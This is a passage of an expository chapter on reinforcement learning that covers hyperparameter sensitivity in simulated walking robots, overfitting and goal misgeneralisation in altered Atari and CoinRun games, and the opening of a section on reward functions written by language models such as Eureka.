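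## Simulated walking robots: sensitivity to hyperparameters

A new policy can also fail when the reward is sound and the environment has not changed, because the training settings do not suit the task. Much of the evidence comes from simulated walking robots, jointed bodies in a physics simulator whose policy sets the force at each joint. The usual ones are HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; Walker2d, which has two legs and can fall over; Ant, which has four legs; and Swimmer, a chain of links in a fluid. All five are rewarded mainly for moving forwards, and some also get a bonus for every step they stay upright. Although the tasks are so alike, settings that work for one robot often don't work for the others.

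### Early errors and random seeds

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, and Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of this data depends on what the agent has already learned. Suppose the learning rate is slightly too high and an early update makes Hopper lean too far forwards. Hopper now falls after a few steps, so the next update has to learn from experience that contains a lot of falling and almost no hopping. An image classifier, like most machine learning models, trains on data collected beforehand, so after an equally bad update it would see the same photographs again and could recover.

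Chance differences grow in the same way. Patterson and colleagues attribute the variation between runs with identical settings to the networks' random starting weights and the experience each agent happens to collect. An agent that happens to find a good gait early then trains on examples of it, while another may settle into a poor one. The average score can therefore be misleading. If seven runs in ten end at 3,000 and three at 300, the average is 2,190, which no run scored.

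### Reward scale and the discount factor

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change what an algorithm learns. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable actions that keeps the agent exploring. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, one of which returns Δ more than the other, and the bonus has weight τ. The reward and the bonus together are highest when the robot picks the better action with probability

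p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

With τ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, p is over 99.99%. Dividing all rewards by 10 lowers Δ to 0.1 and p to 73%, so the robot makes the worse choice more than a quarter of the time. Dividing τ by 10 as well would restore p to its original value. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) adds that the right weight also depends on how often rewards arrive, because an agent that rarely receives rewards should explore more.

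Reward scale also affects the size of each update. The network that predicts returns often learns from squared errors, so larger rewards produce larger gradients, from which the algorithm calculates its updates. Hafner and colleagues note that squared errors on very large returns can make training diverge, with errors growing instead of shrinking. Many programs prevent this by clipping gradients at a maximum size, but a limit that rarely applies when returns are around 1 may apply at almost every update when they are in the thousands. A learning rate chosen for one reward scale may therefore be unsuitable for another.

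The discount factor γ can change which gait is best, just as it changed the can-collecting robot's best plan. At γ = 0.9, a fall 100 steps ahead has almost no effect on Hopper's discounted return. Patterson and colleagues, like Knox, separate the agent's discount factor from the task's, and when the task has none, they recommend measuring performance by the undiscounted return. Discounted returns calculated with different values of γ are not comparable. A Hopper that earns 1 per step for a full 1,000-step episode has a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 632 at γ = 0.999, although its behaviour is the same.

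Hyperparameters may also affect how well a gait transfers to a different physics simulator. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 9,600 policies, each in one of two physics simulators, and tested them in the other. With PPO and A2C, lower discount factors and higher learning rates were associated with a smaller drop in score from the training simulator to the test simulator. However, some of the small drops may reflect poor learning. A policy that never learned to walk scores badly in both simulators, so its score barely drops, and each policy trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with two or three million in other studies of these robots.

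### Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters

Much of the present concern about hyperparameters goes back to Henderson, Islam and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained the walking robots with four algorithms, including PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and DDPG, which learns from stored past experience. They used five seeds per setting and usually changed one thing at a time. The table shows average final scores after two million steps.

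| Algorithm and robot | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HalfCheetah | Larger policy network | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| PPO, Hopper | Larger policy network | 2,790 | 61 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | Different activation function in the policy network | 2,201 | 2,971 |
| TRPO, HalfCheetah | Different published code, same settings | 1,939 | 205 |

The larger network had layers of 400 and 300 units instead of 64 and 64. PPO is meant to limit how far the policy moves in one round of updates, but Henderson and colleagues found that, by a standard measure of change, the larger network's updates moved the policy about 34 times as far. They suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate or a different limit. Here the return itself collapsed, which points to the training settings rather than the reward. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, larger networks earned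 a high return from bad behaviour.

Rescaling the rewards also had large but inconsistent effects. In one experiment, DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when the researchers multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01.

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves were so far apart that a standard statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 that chance would produce a difference that large, although chance was the only possible cause. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it demonstrates that such a gap can occur but not how often. The result still cast doubt on many published comparisons. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, and some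 averaged only their best runs.

High or steadily rising returns did not always mean that a robot had learned to move properly. Swimmer can earn about 130 by curling up and flailing, and its learning curve rises and levels off as it would in successful training. TRPO's average of 214 suggests that proper swimming earns more. If so, the algorithm is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and the reward is not at fault, even though the behavior looks like reward hacking. A different algorithm or better exploration could help, and the reward may not need rewriting.

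Henderson and colleagues recommended reporting all hyperparameters, running more seeds and showing videos of the trained policies. They also called for algorithms that adapt their own settings to the task.

### A measure of sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning. They call an algorithm sensitive if it needs different hyperparameter settings in different environments to do well.

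They start with the average return over the whole of training, which favours settings that learn quickly. Raw returns are not comparable between robots, since a well-tuned PPO agent averages about 2,300 on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer. For each environment, the researchers therefore collect the results of all algorithms and settings, find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p₅ and p₉₅, and convert each average return p into a normalised score:

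Γ = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

If the percentiles for HalfCheetah were 100 and 2,100, a setting that averaged 1,600 would score 0.75. The very best settings score above 1. Using percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum makes the scale less dependent on a few extreme results.

The sensitivity Φ of an algorithm is the difference between two averages:

Φ = mean over environments of [max over settings of Γ] − max over settings of [mean over environments of Γ]

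The first term is the tuned score, which allows a separate best setting for each environment. The second is the score of the best single setting for all of them. Suppose an algorithm has only two settings:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Best for each environment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so more than a third of the tuned score depends on changing settings between environments. If the search had also included a setting that scored 0.80 in both environments, the best fixed score would be 0.80 and the sensitivity would be 0.15. A coarse search can therefore make an algorithm look more sensitive than it is.

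The measure does not show how hard good settings are to find. If one setting in a thousand works in every environment and the rest fail, the sensitivity is 0, although a random guess would almost certainly fail. An algorithm that learns nothing anywhere also has a sensitivity of 0. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the tuned score.

They add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, which counts how many settings someone has to tune for each environment. It starts from the best fixed setting h* and finds the smallest number of hyperparameters that must differ from it to reach 95% of the tuned score:

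d = n − (largest number of hyperparameters that can stay at their h* values in every environment while the mean score is at least 95% of the tuned score)

Here n is the total number of hyperparameters. Suppose an algorithm has four hyperparameters and a tuned score of 0.90, so the target is 0.855. If tuning the best one gives 0.78, the best two 0.84 and the best three 0.87, then d = 3, because it takes three to reach the target. An algorithm that needs one hyperparameter adjusted for each new robot can have the same sensitivity as one that needs a dozen adjusted.

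### Four million training runs

Adkins and colleagues used these measures to test whether normalisation reduces the need for tuning. Normalisation is a common way to make training less dependent on the scale of its inputs. They compared ordinary PPO with six variants, three of which normalise the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state. The most common method subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation. Advantages of −200, 0 and 200 and advantages of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 both become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Since the reward scale no longer matters, one would expect the same learning rate and entropy weight to suit more robots.

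The researchers varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, the entropy weight τ, and λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on actual rewards before falling back on predicted ones. They tried five values of each, giving 5⁴ = 625 combinations. They ran each combination 200 times on each of the five robots with each of the seven versions of PPO, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

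All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. With the common method, the tuned score rose more than the sensitivity. With the other two, which divide by the spread of recent returns, the sensitivity rose more. The best fixed score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it fell in those two cases. For instance, if the tuned score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and the sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.20, the best fixed score falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Such a change helps someone who tunes for each robot but hurts someone who wants one setting for all of them.

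Hafner and colleagues suggest this may happen because, when rewards are rare, most advantages are noise, and normalising them amplifies the noise. This can be only part of the explanation for walking robots, because they get rewards at almost every step.

None of the six versions both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Compressing the value network's targets lowered the score. Normalising the robot's observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. The pattern mostly held when any one robot was left out.

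The results cover five similar robots, and including several easy environments could make an algorithm look less sensitive. Adkins and colleagues also excluded settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged only the successful runs of the others. Divergence in 9% of runs therefore didn't lower a setting's score, even though someone training one agent with that setting would have a 9% chance of failure.

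### Which settings matter

These were the best of the 625 settings for ordinary PPO on each robot. The last two columns show the average return during training and its standard deviation between seeds.

| Robot | λ | Entropy weight | Policy learning rate | Value learning rate | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 39 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2,312 | 172 |
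| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,003 | 71 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33 | 9 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 761 | 92 |

The best entropy weight for Walker2d is 100 times the best one for Hopper, and Hopper needs a policy learning rate ten times lower than any other robot does. Small updates may suit Hopper because it falls over easily. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different algorithm. Ant and HalfCheetah, which touch the floor at several points, did better with larger steps and less exploration noise.

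The standard deviation on Ant is about a quarter of the average. With 200 runs, the standard error of the average is about 2%, but with five it would be about 11%, enough to hide many differences between settings.

Eimer and colleagues also found that few hyperparameters can safely be ignored. They tested DQN, PPO and SAC on walking robots, gridworlds and simple control tasks. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 comparisons. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect in each environment, but they differed between environments. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most in one task and the limit on policy changes mattered most in another. They found few complex interactions between hyperparameters in the two tasks where they looked for them, which suggests that tuning many hyperparameters together may be easier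 than Henderson and colleagues feared.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026), the largest recent study, examined learning from recorded data, in which an algorithm trains only on a fixed set of past experience. It used ten algorithms and 114 datasets, and measured how strongly each hyperparameter correlated with the final score. Usually one to three hyperparameters dominated. In Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm tested. In continuous control, which includes the walking robots, the most important hyperparameter often changed between environments. For one algorithm, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions planned at once mattered more in two datasets from a humanoid robot.

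The study's measure can miss a hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of the range, because scores that rise and then fall may show almost no correlation with its value. The settings still made a large difference when training used recorded data, which a bad early policy cannot affect. Sensitivity to hyperparameters therefore cannot come only from bad policies collecting bad data.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal. When only a few runs are possible, it therefore makes sense to try different settings first, then repeat the few that look best with new seeds. Seeds may matter more when agents collect their own data, because chance then affects the data as well.

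### One configuration for 150 tasks

DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, is the strongest evidence that an algorithm can work without retuning. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on experience that this model generates. With one configuration, it matched or beat specialised algorithms on over 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots.

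Several of its components address the problems of reward scale. It divides returns by the range S between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but never by less than 1, so it shrinks large returns and does not enlarge small, noisy ones. One entropy weight, 0.0003, then works everywhere. It also compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. DreamerV3 limits gradients relative to the size of the network's weights, so the limit does not depend on the scale of the rewards. When Hafner and colleagues removed these and other components one at a time, each proved critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

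DreamerV3's components do not necessarily work on their own. Two of the PPO versions that were more sensitive to hyperparameters used DreamerV3's scaling method, and the version that did worse than ordinary PPO applied symlog to its value targets.

The claim of a single configuration needs qualification, because Hafner and colleagues adjusted two settings between benchmarks. They chose the replay ratio, which sets how often the algorithm reuses each piece of experience, to fit each benchmark's step budget, and they changed the number of environments that ran in parallel. These adjustments are modest compared with retuning every learning rate. The Minecraft result is particularly convincing because extensive tuning would have taken too long. With its default hyperparameters, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game without human data or a staged series of easier tasks,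 and it did so in all ten runs.

DreamerV3 does very well across many tasks with one setting, but this doesn't show that its sensitivity Φ is low, because calculating Φ would also require the best score from tuning each task separately. That distinction matters little to a team that wants good performance without a search. However, DreamerV3 runs about ten times slower than PPO at a typical replay ratio, and by Adkins and colleagues' count it has 41 hyperparameters, compared with 24 for PPO and 3 for Q-learning. Its developers had to find values for all 41, and someone who changes one of them, or whose task is unlike any in the benchmarks, may have to start tuning again.

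### What automated tuning costs

Automated tuning makes good settings easier to find, though the algorithm remains sensitive to them. A grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter, quickly becomes impractical. Three values for each of seven hyperparameters require 3⁷ = 2,187 runs. Eimer and colleagues showed that better methods match or beat grid searches with less than a twelfth of the compute. Even random search often found good settings within the equivalent of ten full training runs. DEHB, which tests many settings in short runs and continues only the promising ones, gave the most consistent results.

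Population-based methods train several agents at once, replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and then vary their settings. They can change a learning rate during training, but their results were uneven. On Acrobot, a task where a lower score is better, the population-based method scored 94 when it tuned only the learning rate and 305 when it tuned every setting, while DEHB scored 71 in both cases. On another task, the population-based method did best when it tuned every setting. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which AI agents adjust a language model's training during the run.

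For continuous control learned from recorded data, Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials. They also built new default settings from the best runs in other environments. These defaults achieved about half of the gain from full tuning without any trials on the new task. Their study used nearly one million GPU-hours, and Adkins and colleagues' experiment used about 39,000 (4.5 GPU-years). A single project needs far less computation, but it may have to repeat the search whenever the task changes.

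The winning setting may still disappoint when someone uses it again. Besides overfitting to the tuning seeds, a search can choose a setting that usually works well but sometimes fails completely. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, warn that such failures lead to expensive retraining. They therefore subtract a penalty for variation between runs:

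tuning score = average return − α × variance of the return

Suppose setting A returns 1 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while setting B always returns 0.85. A has the higher average, 0.9, but its variance is 0.09. With α = 1, A scores 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 and B scores 0.85, so the search picks B. The formula also depends on the reward scale. If all returns were a tenth as large, A would score 0.0891 and B 0.085, and the search would pick A. Che and colleagues rescale the results in advance to deal with this.

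Estimating the variance requires repeated runs, so their method runs each setting between 2 and 20 times and stops early once the setting is unlikely to beat the best one so far. They tested it on 19 combinations of algorithm and environment, using results from 512 settings per combination and 50 seeds per setting. It generally did better than searches that ignored the variance or repeated every setting equally often, but it did poorly in some gridworlds where very few settings worked.

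A tuning program also needs the right measure of success. If it ranks settings by a proxy reward that a policy can exploit, it may select the settings whose policies exploit the proxy most, much as larger networks exploited it more in the traffic simulator. Comparing finished runs on the task metric avoids this, even when that metric is too sparse to use as the training reward.

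## Altered Atari games: policies fitted to one version of a task

Bad settings spoiled the walking robots' training. The game-playing agents in this section trained well, often scoring far above human experts, and failed only when someone changed the game afterwards. Their policies had become fitted to one version of the game. The scoring rules stayed the same in nearly all of these tests, so a new reward would not have helped.

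### Early evidence from Breakout, Freeway and CoinRun

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a close relative of A2C, on the ordinary game and then tested it with the paddle moved up a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points per episode, or 11.1 if it also received the positions of objects. Their own system, which learns causal rules about objects and uses those rules to plan, scored 41.4. The paper gives no score for A3C on ordinary Breakout, so the size of its drop is unknown. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies used.

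Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on the alternative modes that Atari's designers built into their games for variety. They trained it for 50 million frames on the default modes of four games. In one of these, Freeway, the player earns a point each time a chicken crosses a busy road. DQN scored about 31 in the default mode, 15.8 when some cars varied their speed and 0.2 when the traffic was faster and heavier. Repeating the best single action would have scored 5.0 in that last mode. As training went on, scores in the modes with heavier traffic rose and then fell, a classic sign of overfitting.

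CoinRun is a game that tests whether an agent can handle new levels when the rules stay the same. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the right. A program generates the levels, so there is no limit to their number. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in all.

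### Editing a game's memory

Because the source code of Atari games is not public, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the games by overwriting the console's working memory while they run. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. For other changes, the right cell is harder to find. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step.

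*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of over 33 games, concentrating on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. An agent that fails in heavier traffic may simply find the game too hard, but added difficulty can't explain a failure when all the cars have stopped.

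The researchers tested six algorithms that learn from the screen image, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, and several agents that receive information about objects instead. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play. Each then played 30 episodes of every version without further training. The tests covered 17 games and 32 variations.

To check that the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues tested 15 of the games, with one variation of each, on people recruited online. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for technical problems or inactivity. The results are therefore based on 128 participants, although the paper gives the number as 134 in one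 place.

### People and agents on the same changes

These are some of the average scores, with the original game first and the variation second. They exclude episodes with unusually high or low scores.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong, opponent frozen while the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
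| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Games differ in how many points they award, so Blüml and colleagues also calculate a relative change:

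change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

V and O are the scores on the variation and the original, and R_V and R_O are the scores of an agent that acts at random. In Ms Pac-Man, this agent scores 202 on the variation and 244 on the original. The change is therefore (472 − 753) / 753 ≈ −37% for people and about −87% for IMPALA.

By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other screen-based algorithms did worse overall. People improved on 13 games and declined slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms Pac-Man. IMPALA's loss on Bowling, one of the ten, is doubtful. Its raw score rose from 45 to 62, which counts as a loss only because random play scores 90 in the easier version.

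Some of the changes are hard to see. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three pixels cut it to 475. PPO's score did not fall with the one-pixel shift.

The results also depend on exactly how the game is changed. In Freeway, with the cars stopped as in the table, IMPALA scored 35 and PPO scored 8. In another version, with the cars stopped in different places, IMPALA scored 11 and PPO scored 39. Testing only one of these versions would have led to the wrong conclusion about which agent handles stopped cars better.

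### How Pong teaches the wrong rule

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent controls the left paddle, moving it up when the ball is higher and down when the ball is lower, so this paddle is nearly always level with the ball. An agent can therefore find the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

The frozen-opponent variation separates the two. After the opponent returns the ball, its paddle stays still until the agent has hit the ball back. Suppose the ball is at a height of 60 (the numbers are invented):

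| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | An agent that follows the ball | An agent that follows the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | 60 | Moves to 60 and hits it | Moves to 60 and hits it |
| Opponent frozen | 60 | 20 | Moves to 60 and hits it | Moves to 20 and misses |

In training, following the ball and following the paddle lead to the same actions and earn the same points, so the points do not favor following the ball. Doubling the points for a win would not change this, because both rules would earn twice as much. Machine learning researchers call a rule like following the paddle a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training data because of a coincidence that may not hold elsewhere.

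Looking inside the network is not enough to find the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues show which parts of the image most affect a Pong agent's decisions. These importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly, but hiding or freezing the opponent reveals the shortcut.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that fails in a changed game may do nothing useful, or it may play skilfully towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the second failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

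Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, where the coin is the only source of reward and is always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level.

Scores alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent did not go after the moved coin but still collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava on its way right.

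In another example from Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The agent came to treat keys as valuable even though the designer had not added a shaping reward for collecting them, which would have been the obvious explanation.

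Overfitting to one version of a task is different from reward misspecification, and the two can usually be distinguished by checking the training reward. The boat that circled in the lagoon earned a high score for behaviour nobody wanted. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, which is correct because it has failed the task. If a robot drives through lava because its written reward has no penalty for doing so, the reward is misspecified, even though the failure appears only in new terrain. Krakovna and colleagues would count the CoinRun levels as part of the specification, which would make the designer's choice of levels a specification error. The fix would still be to change the levels, not the reward.

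### Other explanations for the failures

Freezing Pong's opponent also produces images that never occur in training, with the ball far above or below the opponent's paddle. The agent may have learned to follow the paddle, or its network might just respond more or less arbitrarily to these unfamiliar images. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require checking whether the agent moves towards the height of the frozen paddle.

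Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in CoinRun. The coin had always been next to a wall during training, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall instead of simply to the right. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different cues.

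They also propose a formal criterion, which compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a policy pursuing none. In a small gridworld, the criterion assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation is impractical for large environments.

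Many of the failures in HackAtari probably have little to do with goals. A change of colour can stop a network from recognising the paddle it controls, and such changes largely did not affect the object-based agents. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritise punching over the rescue. Removing the monkeys makes the rescue safe but takes away those points. If the designer wanted the joey rescued, the original reward also contributed to the failure.

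On average across the variations, IMPALA stayed above the level of human experts. It scored 0 in Kangaroo, Frostbite, Bank Heist and Seaquest, but very high scores on other games kept the average up. A large relative loss also doesn't always mean bad play. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still got 76 points, compared with 30.5 for an expert on the original game and about 10 for the study's participants on the variation.

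Nobody knows exactly why IMPALA coped better. Its larger network may have helped, since Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with this kind of network did better on unseen CoinRun levels whatever the size of the training set. Larger networks did more harm in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, but the reward there was faulty. However, Blüml and colleagues describe their PPO agents' network as similar to IMPALA's in the appendix, but as smaller in the main text. If the appendix is correct, network size cannot fully explain the difference.

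The object-based agents generally did better than PPO trained on images. The most robust, SCoBots, choose actions with decision trees, and their performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents did badly on most changes to the gameplay. Object information also may not fully explain their advantage over PPO, because some of them trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, and DQN's results on Freeway suggest that shorter training can reduce overfitting.

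The comparison with people has weaknesses too. Participants always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. They were also beginners at most of the games, so their scores had less room to fall. In the new Ms Pac-Man maze, DQN and IMPALA scored about as much as the participants. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people's scores fell there because they were tired or had learned a safe route through the first maze. Relying on a learned route would be a mild form of the same overfitting.

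Some of people's gains on the altered games come from the scoring. In Asterix, changing the character raised people's average score from 1,358 to 20,384, but it also raised the score from random play from 219 to 2,063, so the items were evidently worth more. Scoring does not explain why a trained agent cannot cross a road where every car has stopped. The study clearly shows that these policies are brittle, but it is weaker evidence of how much people and agents differ, and it did not include world-model agents such as DreamerV3.

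### What varied training levels change

If two rules lead to the same behaviour in every training level, the designer can add levels where they lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour when the coin was not in its usual place, and doing it in more levels improved the behaviour further.

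It is surprising that so few random levels were enough. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in about 55% of the random levels, as in the 2023 study, it misses the coin in the other 45%. When 2% of levels are random, it therefore loses only about 0.02 × 0.45 ≈ 0.9% of its reward by running right. But this small loss always penalizes running right, and going for the coin avoids it.

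*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. Other games need more variety in where the reward is placed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, playing a mouse, to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese placed in regions of different sizes around the top right corner. The agent still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

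The number of levels matters less than what varies between them. The agent in the 2023 study had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues' 16,000, and had learned to handle new obstacles. It still ran past the coin, because the coin had been at the right-hand end of every training level. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels built to test generalisation. Langosco and colleagues produced most of their failures by changing these games slightly. A designer has to guess which features will change later and vary those in training, as robot designers do with randomised physics.

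Other methods reduce overfitting without new levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved test scores by penalising large network weights, covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles and, most effectively, making the agent's actions more random. These methods make it harder to memorise a level, but the agent can't learn from them that the coin matters if the coin never moves.

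### What retraining recovers

An agent that fails in a changed game may recover quickly if it can train in it. Farebrother and colleagues continued DQN's training in the new modes for 10 million frames, a fifth of the original training, or for 50 million. They used both ordinary networks and regularised ones, which had originally been trained with a penalty on large weights and with some units randomly switched off.

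| Game and new mode | No further training | 10 million frames | 10 million, regularised | 50 million, regularised | 50 million from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, heavier traffic | 0.2 | 2.9 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, varying speeds | 15.8 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 618 | 702 | 1,034 | 754 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 12 | 48 | 96 | 68 |
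| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 221 | 323 | 4,105 | 1,425 |
| Hero, starting at a later level | 34 | 74 | 85 | 211 | 326 |

The first column gives scores for networks trained without regularisation. Regularisation raised some of those scores, for example from 0.2 to 5.8 in Freeway's heavier traffic, but it helped much more when the networks were trained further. After 50 million more frames, the regularised networks beat training from scratch in every row except the last. In Freeway, part of the advantage is that the old policy already moves up the screen and so finds the reward sooner.

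Short retraining can also lower scores at first. In Breakout, the ordinary network's score fell from 43 to 12 after 10 million frames and passed its starting level only later. Ten million frames is about 46 hours of play, whereas HackAtari's participants had 15 minutes.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents directly on some of their variations for 10 million frames. In Pong with the frozen opponent, PPO scored −12.6 after training on the original game and 18.1 after training on the variation. In the new Ms Pac-Man maze, the scores were 456 and 2,228. The algorithm and the reward were good enough for both versions of these games, and the agents trained on the originals scored lower because they had never trained on the variations.

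PPO scored 0 in Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels, even when it trained on those versions. People found both versions easy. The agents probably never reached the first reward by chance. More training might eventually succeed, but shaping or easier starting positions would be more promising. Delfosse and colleagues built a Kangaroo variation that starts the mother on a random floor, so she sometimes begins close to her joey.

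## Rewards written by language models

Shaping might help the agents that never scored in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, but someone has to write it, and people make mistakes even when they have only four numbers to choose. Language models can now write a reward as program code and revise it using the results of training, so a search can test dozens of rewards without a person watching each one. This is still trial and error, usually with one algorithm, one set of hyperparameters and one environment, so it could produce the same overfitted and misspecified rewards faster than human designers do.

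### One round of Eureka

The best-known system is *Eureka* (2023). A language model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best on the task metric, and shows the model how the value of each part of that reward changed during training. The model then writes revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

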